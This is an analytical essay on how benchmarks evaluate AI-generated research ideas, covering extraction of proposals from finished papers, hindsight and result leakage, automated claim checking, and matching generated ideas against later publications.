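In mathematics, models have had ideas that worked and that no human had found. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form at most five such pairs, when they make two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that it can grow faster than that, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

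This is better evidence of an original idea than any panel's score, because nobody had to guess whether the approach would succeed and the model can't have remembered an answer that didn't exist yet. It rules out the general claim that language models only rearrange what people already know.

Solving Erdős's problem is much weaker evidence of how good a model's research proposals are. Erdős had supplied the question, and eighty years of failed attempts had shown that it was hard and worth answering. A model that proposes its own project has to find such a question first. Failed attempts also matter less in mathematics. If a system tries a thousand approaches and one leads to a valid proof, the other 999 don't count against it, whereas a laboratory that funded a thousand proposals to get one success would have wasted nearly all its money. And a valid proof is complete, while many of the 43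 executed projects ended in small or mixed gains that depended on the dataset, the comparison and the skill of whoever did the work.

Even a computer-checked proof can leave work for people. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science, describes mathematicians trying to extract a readable argument from a formally verified proof that nobody yet understands. Torres also points to an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication in which the computer-checked statement differs from the theorem in the text. A computer can confirm that the steps are valid, but a person still has to check that they prove the intended result.

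## How a model turns a finished paper into a benchmark input

A benchmark designer who wants a thousand human research ideas can't simply collect them, because they are expensive to commission ($300 each in the 2024 comparison) and researchers seldom publish the proposals that led to their papers.

Finished papers are plentiful, and a language model can turn one into an extracted description at almost no cost. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) train a model to propose ideas that are likely to attract citations. They estimate that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, can extract ideas from 100,000 papers for a total of $75, a quarter of the price of one expert idea.

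Papers also come with review scores, citation counts or benchmark results, which a designer can use to judge the ideas. A model writes every description to the same template, but this only guarantees the same headings, so the ideas may be less comparable than they seem. For example, one description may include every control experiment under "Experiments" while another omits them all.

### From paper to description

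The designer starts by choosing papers. Older ones carry a high risk of contamination, meaning that the models being tested saw them in training, but newer ones may contain "human" ideas that a model helped to write. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, studied whether software can tell human ideas from machine ones after repeated paraphrasing. They needed ideas that no chatbot had helped to write, so they took 846 computer science papers from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT came out. Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, tested how well models turn an idea into a full research plan. They wanted papers that the models had not seen in training, so they used papers from a 2025 conference and dropped any that had been online before October 2024.

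The paper that reports a method's score is not always the one that introduced the method. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, train models to predict which of two methods scored higher on a benchmark. They took the methods from online leaderboards, which link each score to the paper that reports it. A paper that had only rerun somebody else's method would yield a vague or incomplete description, so the team had a model trace each method to its original paper. Two experts checked the cases where the model had little confidence. This added 908 papers to the collection.

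Software then converts each paper to plain text. Mule and colleagues lost 76 of those 908 papers to conversion errors they couldn't fix. Designers may also shorten the text. Kale and colleagues cut the appendix, where machine learning researchers often put extra comparisons and control experiments.

The next step is to prompt a model to fill in fixed fields. The fields and the source text vary a lot:

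| Designers | What the model reads | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Full paper | Hypothesis, related work, short abstract, experiments and limitations |
| Mule and colleagues | Full paper | One passage on how the method works |
| Shahriar and colleagues | First two pages | One paragraph on the problem |
| Huang and colleagues | Abstract for the idea, full paper for the plan | A short idea, and a plan in five sections |
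| Kale and colleagues | Full paper without references and appendix | A goal of 4–6 sentences and an idea of 8–12 |

The same prompt usually tells the model to remove the results. Ho and colleagues ban phrases such as "we show" and "outperforms" from the hypothesis and allow "we propose" and "we hypothesize". Huang and colleagues ask for planning language ("we will"), and Mule and colleagues ask the model to write as though proposing the idea for the first time.

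Many designers also remove the method's name from the description, because a model that recognises a famous name may remember how well the method worked. In small trials, however, Huang and colleagues found that a search engine could still locate a paper from its extracted idea alone. Some of the models they tested could search the literature, so the team blocked access to the source paper, every paper that cited it, and everything published after the conference deadline.

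Anonymity also conflicts with precision. Ho and colleagues tell the model to keep the exact names of datasets, because a judge needs to know what data an experiment uses to decide whether it suits the hypothesis. But the name of a rarely used dataset can identify a paper almost as surely as its title.

### Four faults in one description

Suppose again that a team carried out the invented project on agreement across languages. It dropped Hindi, one of its four languages, because the Hindi answers were useless. It also added a control that a reviewer required, in which the model answers each question three times in English. The published paper describes three languages, automatic translation and the English control. It concludes that agreement across languages is a better sign of whether the model is guessing than the model's stated confidence.

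An extraction model might produce this:

> We propose that comparing a language model's answers across several languages reliably shows when it is guessing. We will ask 1,000 trivia questions in English, Spanish and Swahili, and professional translators will translate the Spanish and Swahili answers into English. We will use the share of matching answers as a confidence score and compare it with the confidence the model states when asked.

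It reads like a proposal, but it has four faults:

| Fault | In the description | In the project | Likely effect on a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | Professional translators | The team used software | The plan looks more careful |
| Omitted control | No repeated questions in English | The team ran this control | The plan looks less sound |
| Result leakage | "Reliably reveal" | The team learned this from the experiment | The method looks more likely to work |
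| Hindsight | Three languages, all useful | The team planned four | The plan looks better thought out |

Extraction errors can raise some scores and lower others, so their effect varies from one human idea to the next. A judge might rate this description too high on expected effectiveness and too low on soundness, while errors in the next paper's description might do the opposite.

The omitted control could also lower a good judge's score. A model that rejected this plan for lacking the English comparison would be right about the description it was given, but its answer would count as an error if the benchmark took its label from reviewers who had seen the control in the full paper.

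A list of banned phrases would not catch this leaked result, because "reliably" is not on the list and the sentence begins with the approved "we propose". To catch it, a checker has to consider what the team could have known before the experiment.

### Why hindsight survives a perfect extraction

A better model might avoid inventing translators, include the English control and delete "reliably". It still couldn't restore the Hindi answers, because the paper never mentions them. Authors normally describe the method they ended up with, so rewriting that description in the future tense doesn't recover the idea they started with.

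The same happens in real research. One AI proposal among the 43 executed projects named a dataset that doesn't exist. A perfect extraction from the finished paper would name the replacement dataset, so a judge would never learn of the mistake. Since both the original proposals and the finished papers exist for these projects, researchers could also measure hindsight by extracting ideas from the papers and having experts compare them with the proposals.

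A published example from SoundnessBench has a similar problem. The source paper, *Identifiability for Gaussian Processes with Holomorphic Kernels*, is about when data are enough to determine the settings of a statistical method for fitting curves. In the extracted proposal, the purpose of the experiments is "to empirically support the theoretical results". A judge can tell from this phrase that the authors had already proved something, because someone who had only planned the research would have no theoretical results to support. Yet the extraction prompt forbids revealing whether the hypothesis was confirmed.

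Ideas are probably hard to extract from theory papers, because the natural way to state the idea is to state the theorem, which is also the result. A model could instead write "we will try to find out which settings the data can determine", but that might leave out most of the insight.

Ho and colleagues also take each proposal's limitations from the finished paper, where authors may list problems they discovered only by doing the work. The models they test are given only the hypothesis and the experiments, so their input doesn't include this particular hindsight. A benchmark that showed a judge every field would make the human researchers look unusually candid about the weaknesses of their proposals.

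The only reliable way to avoid hindsight is to use a document written before the research, such as a grant application, a preregistered plan or one of the fellowship proposals used in TASTE. Such documents are scarce, which is why benchmark builders extract ideas from finished papers instead.

### Seed prompts that point to the answer

A designer can also have a model extract just the problem from a paper, then ask other models to solve it. This creates a special risk of leakage, because the model that writes the problem has read the solution. That model may describe the problem as the lack of whatever the authors built.

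Shahriar and colleagues try to prevent this in two ways. They give the model only the first two pages of the paper, which leaves out most of the technical detail. Their prompt asks for a single paragraph on the main problem and forbids any hint of the solution. But the first two pages usually contain the abstract and introduction, where authors announce their solution, so keeping it out of the paragraph depends on how well the model follows the instruction.

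The worked example in their appendix shows how it can fail. The source is a 2021 paper by Alet and colleagues about few-shot program induction, in which a system works out a program from a few examples of its input and output. Alet's team built a large collection of practice tasks for such systems by cutting small pieces out of programs people had written for coding competitions. They took the input and output examples from the tests that came with the programs.

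The main difficulty in the extracted problem is "the lack of a substantial, real-world dataset". The problem also includes the programming language C++ and the requirement that tasks have well-defined examples of input and output. Given this prompt, a model proposed building a dataset of real C++ tasks from public code repositories, with input and output examples.

The two ideas look alike, but most of what they share was already in the prompt. The model added the code repositories, expert reviewers and some crowdsourcing. It didn't propose cutting longer programs into pieces, which wasn't in the prompt and was arguably the clever part of the original. A judge who saw only the two ideas might conclude that the model had independently reached the researchers' insight.

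A more neutral prompt would have been that learning systems do badly when they must infer a program from a few examples. A model could then have proposed a new dataset, a new training method or a different way to search for programs. In defence of the extraction, the lack of data may have been the problem the authors set out to solve, and it is hard to describe the need for a dataset without revealing that the answer is a dataset.

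The leak also matters less for Shahriar and colleagues' question, which was whether software can identify the source of an idea. If the human and machine ideas were about different things, the software could tell them apart by topic. A prompt that keeps the two ideas close together helps prevent this, though it would be a poor test of originality.

The research goals from Kale and colleagues have the same problem, although they instructed the extracting model to keep the goal separate from the method. Three of the five goals they publish as examples name the main technique. One is to detect faked faces with vision transformers, a type of image model. Another is to improve image classification "using self-supervised learning", or learning from unlabelled data, and the third is to use language models for emergency response. Each model they tested then proposed an idea that used the technique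 in the goal. Kale and colleagues presumably chose the examples to compare the models, so the examples can't show how common such leaks are.

The best measurement so far comes from the large survey of scientists, in which annotators found clues in up to 18% of the prompts they checked, even after filtering. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues read every prompt and discarded those that contained clues, which is practical for 45 questions but not for 100,000.

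Making every prompt vaguer is also only a partial solution. The broader the problem, the more likely a model is to pursue a different part of it, and the less meaningful it is to compare its idea with the original paper. Designers have to decide how much of the original researchers' thinking to reveal, and readers can't tell how much a study revealed if it doesn't publish its prompts.

### Checking an extraction claim by claim

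Nobody can read a thousand papers carefully to check a thousand descriptions, so Ho and colleagues automate the work. Their procedure for SoundnessBench has five steps:

1. Convert the paper to text and cut it into overlapping passages.
2. Have GPT-5.4 split the extracted hypothesis and experiments into short factual claims, leaving out any claims about results.
3. For each claim, retrieve the most relevant passages with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim.
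4. Show the claim and the passages to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answers yes or no to whether the passages directly support the claim.
5. Calculate the share of supported claims, and keep the extraction if the share is at least 0.7.

The score is therefore

*ρ* = (number of supported claims) / (number of claims)

If GPT-5.4 splits the description of the language project into ten claims and one of them, about the professional translators, has no support in the paper, the description scores 0.9 and passes. It would still pass if two more of the ten were unsupported, because seven supported claims are enough. The Gaussian process extraction produced 17 claims, so it could pass with five unsupported.

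The other three faults don't lower the score. Leaving out the English control and Hindi produces no claims to check, and the claim that the team used three languages is true. GPT-5.4 should skip the leaked result because it is instructed to ignore outcomes. If it did include that claim, the checker would probably approve it, because the paper does conclude that the method works. The Gaussian process extraction, which mentions theoretical results, got a perfect score.

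The check thus measures precision, the share of the description that comes from the paper. It doesn't measure recall, the share of the paper's plan that made it into the description. One could test recall by splitting the paper's methods section into claims and looking for each one in the description.

Recall matters a lot for a benchmark about soundness because a plan's quality often depends on whether it includes one particular comparison. The extraction prompt has the model leave out anything it is uncertain about. This is a sensible guard against made-up details, but it makes omissions more likely, and the check can't catch them.

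Another SoundnessBench proposal describes a speech system that learns from sound and video together but needs only one of them in use, which should make it more efficient. The first experiment is supposed to compare efficiency, but the listed measures cover only speech quality. When GPT-5.4 judged the proposal, it objected that nothing measured how much computation the system uses. The omission could come from the original research or from the extraction, and a reader can't tell which from the description alone.

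The 70% threshold is defensible because the checker makes mistakes too. For instance, the search can miss the right passage when the claim uses different words. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. A flawless extraction with 17 claims would then get a perfect score only 42% of the time (0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42), so requiring a perfect score would discard most of the good extractions. The threshold is also only a minimum, and both proposals that Ho and colleagues print to illustrate their format had support for every claim.

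Still, a wrong batch size counts as much as an invented control experiment in a single percentage of unsupported claims. It would be safer to set aside every description with an unsupported claim and have a person check just those claims, which would take far less time than reading whole papers.

### How often extractions are wrong

There are few measurements of how accurate extraction is, and some of the checks that designers report don't produce an error rate.

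Huang and colleagues asked eight doctoral students and researchers each to choose a paper from their own field and rate how accurately the extracted plan captured it. Average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.88 on a five-point scale, where 4 means acceptable with some issues. The plans scored highest on ethics (4.88) and resources (4.50), and lower on related literature (4.00) and methods (4.06), where there is more technical detail to get wrong. The methods ratings varied enough that at least one expert must have given less than a 4.

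This is encouraging, but eight papers are too few to rule out serious errors. If one extraction in five were badly wrong, a random sample of eight would contain no bad ones about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). At least four of the papers had also appeared at conferences other than the one the benchmark uses. And the experts rated the plans, on which the answer key is based, not the short ideas that the tested models receive as prompts.

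Kale and colleagues chose their prompt more carefully, writing seven versions and trying each on 15 papers. People and a model judge then compared the 105 outputs with the full papers on eight criteria, including faithfulness, completeness and the removal of results. The team used the best prompt for all 100,000 papers but did not publish the scores, so readers know that it beat the other six but not how accurate it was.

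The winning prompt may encourage the model to invent details. It requires 8 to 12 detailed sentences about the method and, where the paper is incomplete, the fullest reconstruction possible without inventing anything. That is hard to do when a paper contains little information. Ho and colleagues instead tell the model to omit whatever is uncertain, so the two datasets probably have different faults.

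Some results may also have survived the extraction. Kale and colleagues trained a model on the extracted ideas, then trained it further to write ideas that should attract citations. After this training, its proposal for detecting faked faces included the claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built the system. Before training, the model made no such claim when given the same goal. It may have learned to do so from descriptions that still contained results, though the later training could also have caused it. The researchers acknowledge that extraction errors can carry over into their models.

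Mule and colleagues compared the idea summaries in their test set with the original papers by hand. About 4% were incomplete, including one that left out a special loss function (the quantity a model learns to minimise) that was part of the idea. About 8% were incorrect. Some errors were small, such as a wrong output size, but others changed the whole idea. In one case, the paper described ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, but the summary added an adversarial component, in which parts of a system train by competing with each other. The authors don't say how many of the 8% were this serious.

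They corrected the smaller errors and removed the ideas that were completely wrong. They also looked for leftover results and either deleted them or dropped the idea, but they don't report how often this happened. Their figures don't measure hindsight because comparing a summary with its paper can't reveal it.

The faults total 12%, but they affect a larger share of comparisons when a benchmark compares ideas in pairs. If the faults are independent and each faulty summary falls into only one category, the chance that both summaries in a pair are sound is 0.88², or about 77%, so nearly a quarter of the pairs in an unchecked benchmark would contain at least one faulty description. Many of those faults wouldn't change which idea looks better, but a missing loss function might be the reason one method won.

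Mule and colleagues describe this audit only for the test set. At the same rates, about 350 of the 2,893 ideas in their training set would be faulty. Checking the test set first makes sense because errors there directly distort the reported score, while errors in the training set mostly make the trained model worse. The error rate may be lower with newer models, because most of the extraction models these designers name date from 2025 or earlier. It may be higher for longer or less clearly written papers, or in fields where the designers can't spot an invented detail.

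## Published papers as the answer key

Some benchmarks treat a published paper's idea as the correct answer. The designer gives earlier literature to a model, asks it for an idea, and scores the idea by how closely it resembles the paper's. This method needs no expert judges and can cover thousands of papers, but it assumes the model should have had the same idea as the researchers.

### Two early benchmarks

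*IdeaBench* (Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,374 biomedical papers from 2024 as targets. For each target, a model received the abstracts of either five selected references or all of them, and wrote three hypotheses. GPT-4o then rated the overlap between the closest hypothesis and the target's abstract on a scale from 1 to 10.

These ratings are easy to get, apparently because a text can score well by containing the right terms. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored high on overlap even though much of its output was irrelevant or incoherent, and the team left it out of the main results.

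The benchmark's main measure, the Insight Score, doesn't reward closeness. GPT-4o rewrites the target's abstract as a reference idea and then ranks it among the model's own ideas by novelty or feasibility. If *r* is the reference idea's rank and *n* is the number of generated ideas, then

Insight Score = average of (*r* − 1) / *n* over all target papers

A reference idea ranked third out of four gives a score of (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67. Scores range from 0, if the published idea always came first, to 1, if it always came last. With all the references, GPT-4o scored 0.77 for novelty and 0.17 for feasibility. Its ideas usually ranked above the published ones on novelty and below them on feasibility, but GPT-4o was judging its own work. The published ideas may also have benefited from result leakage, since the extraction prompt called for "a high-level summary of the findings".

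Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Idea Bench 2025*, used 3,495 papers from AI conferences and excluded any published before October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends. For each target, the model DeepSeek V3 picked out ten heavily cited works from the reference list, and two researchers chose five of them as the likely inspiration. An idea-generating system receives the content of these five papers and the target's topic. DeepSeek V3 also extracts the reference idea, which consists of a motivation and an experiment plan, and rates each generated idea's similarity to it from 0 to 5. Only the best idea counts:

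*S* = max over *j* of *F*(idea *j*, reference idea)

Qiu and colleagues tested four systems, each using GPT-4o to write two ideas per target. The AI Scientist came closest to the targets, with average similarity ratings (*F*) of 3.6 for motivation and 2.7 for experiment plans.

For a second score, DeepSeek V3 is given the reference idea and three other papers' ideas, two of them from the inspiration papers, and picks the one that a generated idea most resembles. A system succeeds if either of its two ideas is matched to the reference idea, which would happen 44% of the time if the judge picked at random (1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44). The systems succeeded 51–61% of the time on motivation but only 38–46% of the time on experiment plans, which is about the rate expected by chance. This is a demanding comparison, because the systems had just read two of the wrong answers.

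### One background, many good ideas

*ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a system that finds gaps in the AI literature and proposes hypotheses to fill them. Choi considered evaluating the system on AI Idea Bench 2025 but decided against it, mainly because an idea scores well only if it resembles one particular paper. An idea that appears in a different paper still scores low.

Choi also objected that newer models may have seen the target papers in training, and that five papers are too few for a system designed to read many. A developer has an interest in rejecting a test that might make a product look bad, but the main objection applies to every system. If ten equally good projects follow from the same literature and a perfect generator proposes one at random, it will miss the published project nine times out of ten. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the same references may lead to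 better ideas than the target paper's, but a measure of overlap counts those ideas as failures.

The input can also make the test too easy, because authors choose their references with their own idea in mind. One target paper in IdeaBench introduces Caduceus, a family of DNA models that adapts Mamba, a design for processing long sequences, to read DNA in both directions and account for the symmetry between its two strands. GPT-4o Mini received all of the paper's references and proposed combining models like Mamba with networks built around the same symmetry. The references presumably included papers on both, so the model mainly had to combine them, while the Caduceus team had to work out which papers were relevant.

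When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini more of each paper's references, the average overlap score rose from 2.6 with one reference to 6.3 with all of them. Some of this increase may come from real insight gained by wider reading, and some from a longer reference list leaving fewer ideas to choose from, but the score can't separate the two.

In AI Idea Bench 2025, the extracted topic can reveal even more of the target paper's idea. One target is MuseChat, which recommends music for videos and lets users explain what they want in a dialogue. The five inspiration papers concern video classification, audio and methods for learning representations, and none of their titles mentions dialogue. But every system was given the topic "a conversational music recommendation system for videos", so a system that proposes a dialogue has only repeated the topic.

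### Stricter limits on what the model sees

Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, tried to keep the input from revealing the answer. Their targets were 643 recent papers from a 2026 machine learning conference and Nature journals in astronomy, chemistry, materials science, medicine and physics. A model sees only the titles and abstracts of references published before the target paper, under neutral labels such as "ref-001". The team drops any reference without a date. The model gets no extracted topic or problem, so nothing in the prompt comes from someone who has read the target.

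Each model proposes five distinct hypotheses. Other models judge whether each hypothesis has the same core idea as the target paper's title and abstract. The match rate is the share of hypotheses judged to match. Of the seven models, all released between February and July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average match rate at 13.3% and Qwen3.7-Max the lowest at 5.9%.

These rates understate how often models find a paper's idea. If a model's five hypotheses for a paper are distinct, only one should match, so a model that found every paper's idea would score 20%. The best single model in each field matched on 14.6% of its hypotheses but had at least one match on 55% of the papers.

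The team also built a pipeline in which the four best models review one another's hypotheses and a tournament selects five out of twenty. This raised the match rate to 36%, but the share of papers with at least one match rose only to 57%. (The 57% is slightly too low because no judge assessed its own model's hypotheses.) On papers where the pipeline found the idea, roughly 60% of its hypotheses were versions of that idea, compared with about a quarter for a single model, so the pipeline mostly repeated correct guesses. The tournament encouraged this because its judges had to choose the hypothesis that best fit the idea implied by the references and were told not to favour novelty. Someone who wants five different projects might prefer the single model.

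The stricter rules do not remove the problem of many valid ideas, as one miss reported by Chen, Fei and colleagues shows. The target paper is about magnons, ripples of magnetisation that behave like particles and can gather in a single quantum state, called a condensate. The researchers followed one condensate as it formed and showed that its waves became synchronised. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed overlapping two separate condensates and looking for interference fringes, as physicists have done with atoms. That could be a good experiment on closely related physics, but every judge correctly followed the rules and rejected it as a match.

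Their example of a successful match has a different weakness. The target paper, *How much do language models memorize?*, measures how many bits a model can store per parameter. Kimi K3 proposed measuring the same thing by training models on random data, which they can only memorize. But the paper had been online since May 2025, about ten months before the estimated end of Kimi K3's training data, so the proposal may have come from that data.

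However, memory doesn't explain most of the results. The best single model averaged 12.4% on the 236 papers that appeared after every model's estimated cutoff, compared with about 15% on all papers. The model judges are a bigger source of uncertainty, because nobody has yet checked their decisions against human ones.

### Matching ideas with everything published later

A test can give credit for more good ideas if it compares them with many later papers instead of one. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, collected 27,589 AI papers from June 2023 to December 2025 and compared two systems that used Llama 3.3 70B to generate ideas. One system read an earlier paper and searched the literature from before June 2023. The other received only a topic name. Each produced 100 ideas.

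Software compares the meanings of ideas and papers, much as the 2024 study did to remove duplicates, and counts a paper as a match if the similarity is at least 0.96. Each paper *p* has an impact score:

*h*(*p*) = 0.6 × *c*(*p*) + 0.4 × *v*(*p*)

Here *c* is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the most cited paper in the collection gets 1 and the least cited gets 0, and *v* is 1 for a paper at a top conference and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the highest *h* among its matches, or zero if it has none.

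| Measure | With literature search | Topic name only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Average impact-weighted score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Model judge: overall quality (1–10) | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Model judge: novelty (1–10) | 6.68 | 7.11 |

The system with literature search scored 2.5 times as high on later impact as the other system, but the model judge's ratings of their overall quality did not differ significantly. Among the search system's ideas, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower on later impact (correlation −0.29). The other system's ideas showed no significant relationship between novelty ratings and later impact. Jiang concludes that model judges overrate ideas that merely sound new.

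That may be true, but a perfect judge of novelty could produce the same negative correlation. An original idea is less likely to resemble what other people publish over the next 30 months, so it will often score zero. The correlation doesn't show whether the judge was wrong or the score missed a good idea. Jiang accepts this bias towards conformity in order to measure how well ideas anticipate real research.

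The 2.5-fold gap also comes more from how often ideas matched a paper than from the impact of the papers they matched. The search system's ideas had a match nearly twice as often, but among ideas with a match, its average score was only about 1.3 times as high. Its median score was 0.403, almost exactly what a top-conference paper with hardly any citations would get. So the score seems to measure mainly whether an idea resembles a top-conference paper.

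The size of the gap depends heavily on the similarity threshold, because nearly all AI texts in the study have similarities between 0.91 and 0.98. The search system leads throughout, but its lead is 1.1-fold at 0.93 and 3.8-fold at 0.965, so "2.5 times better" describes only one threshold. No person or model reads the pairs to check that they share an idea, and Jiang notes that this kind of similarity mostly captures topic. An idea developed from a specific paper may score higher just because it uses more of the vocabulary that later papers use.

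Another problem is that Llama's training data runs to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict, so it may include some of the "future" papers. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but a margin would require the training data to end before the test period begins. Both systems used the same model, so the overlap doesn't by itself explain the gap between them.

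### Vague forecasts and crowded topics

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) openly treat the task as forecasting in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* Their benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, covers 52 machine learning topics with twelve monthly cutoffs each, or 624 episodes. In each episode, a model receives a topic's recent literature and proposes five ideas, which the benchmark compares with papers from roughly the next four months.

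For each idea, software finds the ten most similar later papers. A model judge scores every pair from 0 to 3 on whether the problem (*P*) and the method (*M*) agree, and on how specifically the paper realises the idea (*S*). The pair counts as a match if

*P* + *M* ≥ 5 and *S* ≥ 2

One forecast, for example, proposed an automated search for multi-turn jailbreaks with planned tactics. It matched a paper whose system chooses among seven known attacks, but it did not match another paper whose system discovers its own strategies. The two papers had the same scores for problem and method, and the outcomes differed because of a single point on *S*.

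These are the results when the models first summarised the literature in a paragraph, which worked best. Another model rated the breadth of a sample of ideas without seeing any later papers:

| Model | Episodes with at least one match | Breadth of its ideas (0–12) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53% | Not rated |

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, beat GPT-4.1 by 19 points, but its ideas were much vaguer. Across all the rated forecasts, 21% of the most specific matched a later paper, compared with 41% of the broadest. For example, a forecast that someone will make language models reason more efficiently is nearly certain to come true, but it wouldn't help a researcher choose a project.

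Vagueness may not explain the whole lead. When Li and colleagues required the maximum score for *S*, Qwen2.5-7B still led by 16 points. But *S* measures how well a paper fits the forecast, and a paper can fit a vague forecast very well, so their analysis doesn't estimate how much of the lead comes from better anticipation.

Under the stricter rule, Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 53% to 5%. With a different model judge, it fell from 50% to 19%. Human judgments aren't a firm standard for these matches either. When eight annotators judged pairs from an earlier version of the benchmark, their agreement was 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

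Choi had similar trouble when testing ShadowMiner against later papers. The system proposed 103 hypotheses from literature up to the start of 2026, and OpenAI's o3 found a match for 40 of them in papers published over the following months, though one match was an older paper with a wrong date. When GPT-5 checked the 40, it rejected 22. The success rate is 39% according to o3 alone and about 17% if both models have to agree. o3 matched only one of the 103 hypotheses to papers on an unrelated topic, so it wasn't accepting everything, but telling related ideas apart is much harder.

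Choi's results also hint that scoring ideas by whether they match later papers favors unoriginal ones. Of the hypotheses that a panel of model judges labelled as already covered by existing work, 57% matched a later paper, compared with 34% of those labelled new. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the labels changed a lot when another model assigned them. Unoriginal ideas may match more often because researchers keep publishing on active topics, which gives an idea on one of those topics many chances to match.

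### What a high or low match can show

A high match can be good evidence that a model can arrive at ideas researchers consider worth pursuing, but only if the model hasn't seen the matching paper, the input didn't supply the idea, and the idea is specific enough that most papers on the topic wouldn't match it. Reconstruction comes closest to meeting the first two conditions on its newest papers, although each paper's reference list still narrows the choice. Even a convincing match doesn't show that the idea was original or that it worked, because researchers also publish obvious next steps and methods with tiny gains.

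A useful control for the forecasting tests would be to score ideas from real papers published just before the cutoff as if they were forecasts. If random sets of five of these ideas had a match in 76% of episodes, GPT-4.1's result would be no evidence of more foresight than one could show by proposing what the field had just done.

A low match is very weak evidence about an individual idea. Researchers may take the idea up later or publish it in another field. The search may also miss the right paper, as Choi points out about a procedure that checks only five papers per hypothesis. Or the idea may be a good one that nobody else has had. In *IdeaTaste*, human papers scored well even without an AI counterpart.

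A lower average over hundreds of papers can show that one system is worse than another at predicting what researchers will do, provided that both were tested with the same inputs, number of ideas and matching rule. These tests don't measure whether an idea would be a good next project for a laboratory. An idea that several other groups are about to publish would score very well, but it might be a poor use of the laboratory's time.

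## Extracted proposals and the verdicts attached to them

Benchmark designers who extract ideas from finished papers often label each idea using the paper's review scores, citations or leaderboard results. They can then test a judge on thousands of ideas without hiring experts. But those scores, citations and results reflect more than the few paragraphs the judge sees.

Whether a conference's verdict on a paper is a correct label for the proposal extracted from it depends on the criterion being labeled. Suppose the team behind the invented language project had planned it well, with enough questions and with the control in English, and then found that agreement across languages was no better at revealing guesses than the model's stated confidence. The proposal would be sound, because the experiment answered the question. Reviewers might still reject the paper for its weak results, since conferences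 tend to prefer methods that work. If a designer used that rejection to label the proposal unsound, a model judge that correctly called it sound would lose a point. The same rejection would be a reasonable label for expected effectiveness, because the method did fail.

### The ranker from the 2024 comparison

Si and colleagues used conference acceptance decisions to choose the model that ranked their AI-generated ideas. They collected 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions about language models, converted each into their proposal format, and randomly paired accepted papers with rejected ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs, ahead of Claude 3 Opus (63.5%) and GPT-4o (61.1%). On the proposals that experts scored for the study, the Claude ranker agreed with the experts only 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

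Noise in the experts' scores could explain much of this drop. One half of an idea's judges agreed with the other half 56.1% of the time, so by the formula for expert agreement, each half would be right about 67% of the time. A ranker that is right 71.4% of the time would match labels that accurate only about 57% of the time (0.714 × 0.67 + 0.286 × 0.33 ≈ 0.57). The remaining four points could easily be due to chance, since the top and bottom quarters of the study's 147 ideas contain only about 74. But ICLR's decisions are noisy too, so the ranker's true accuracy on the conference papers was probably above 71.4%, which leaves more of the drop to explain.

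The second task was also harder. The conference papers covered many topics and ranged from very weak to excellent, while the study's ideas were all about prompting. The ranker had chosen a third of those ideas as the best of about 200 per topic, so it had already discarded the proposals it could most easily identify as weak.

The first task may also have been too easy. Its proposals were extracted from finished papers, so they reflected hindsight and may have revealed some of the results. ICLR had also published its decisions before Anthropic released the model, so the model might have memorized some of them.

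The team's other check has a similar weakness. The team ran a tournament among the 1,200 papers and compared the review scores of the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked. The gap was 1.73 points after five rounds and 1.30 after six. The team chose five rounds because that gap was the largest, but more rounds should improve a ranking, so the larger gap was probably lucky.

The ranker may still have been useful, but its score of 71.4% on extracted proposals was a poor guide to how it would do on proposals that nobody had carried out, which were the kind it had to rank.

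### How SoundnessBench gets its labels

Ho and colleagues label proposals by the soundness scores of their papers, a narrower verdict than acceptance. ICLR reviewers score soundness separately, and that score should depend less on whether the results were exciting than acceptance does. Starting from 35,209 submissions between 2022 and 2026, the team kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores. They labeled a proposal "high-soundness" if its paper averaged 3 or more out of 4 and "low-soundness" if it averaged 2 or less, and dropped everything in between. After the claim-by-claim check of the extractions, 641 high-soundness and 458 low-soundness proposals remained.

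The reviewers had still read the full papers, and some of the faults they found can't be seen in a proposal. For example, reviewers of the speech system that learns from sound and video complained about unfair comparisons and missing ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. The extracted proposal lists several comparisons, including one with a sound-only model of the same size. Three leading models approved the plan, and all three specifically praised this comparison. Whether the comparisons were fair may depend on how the team ran them, which the proposal doesn't describe.

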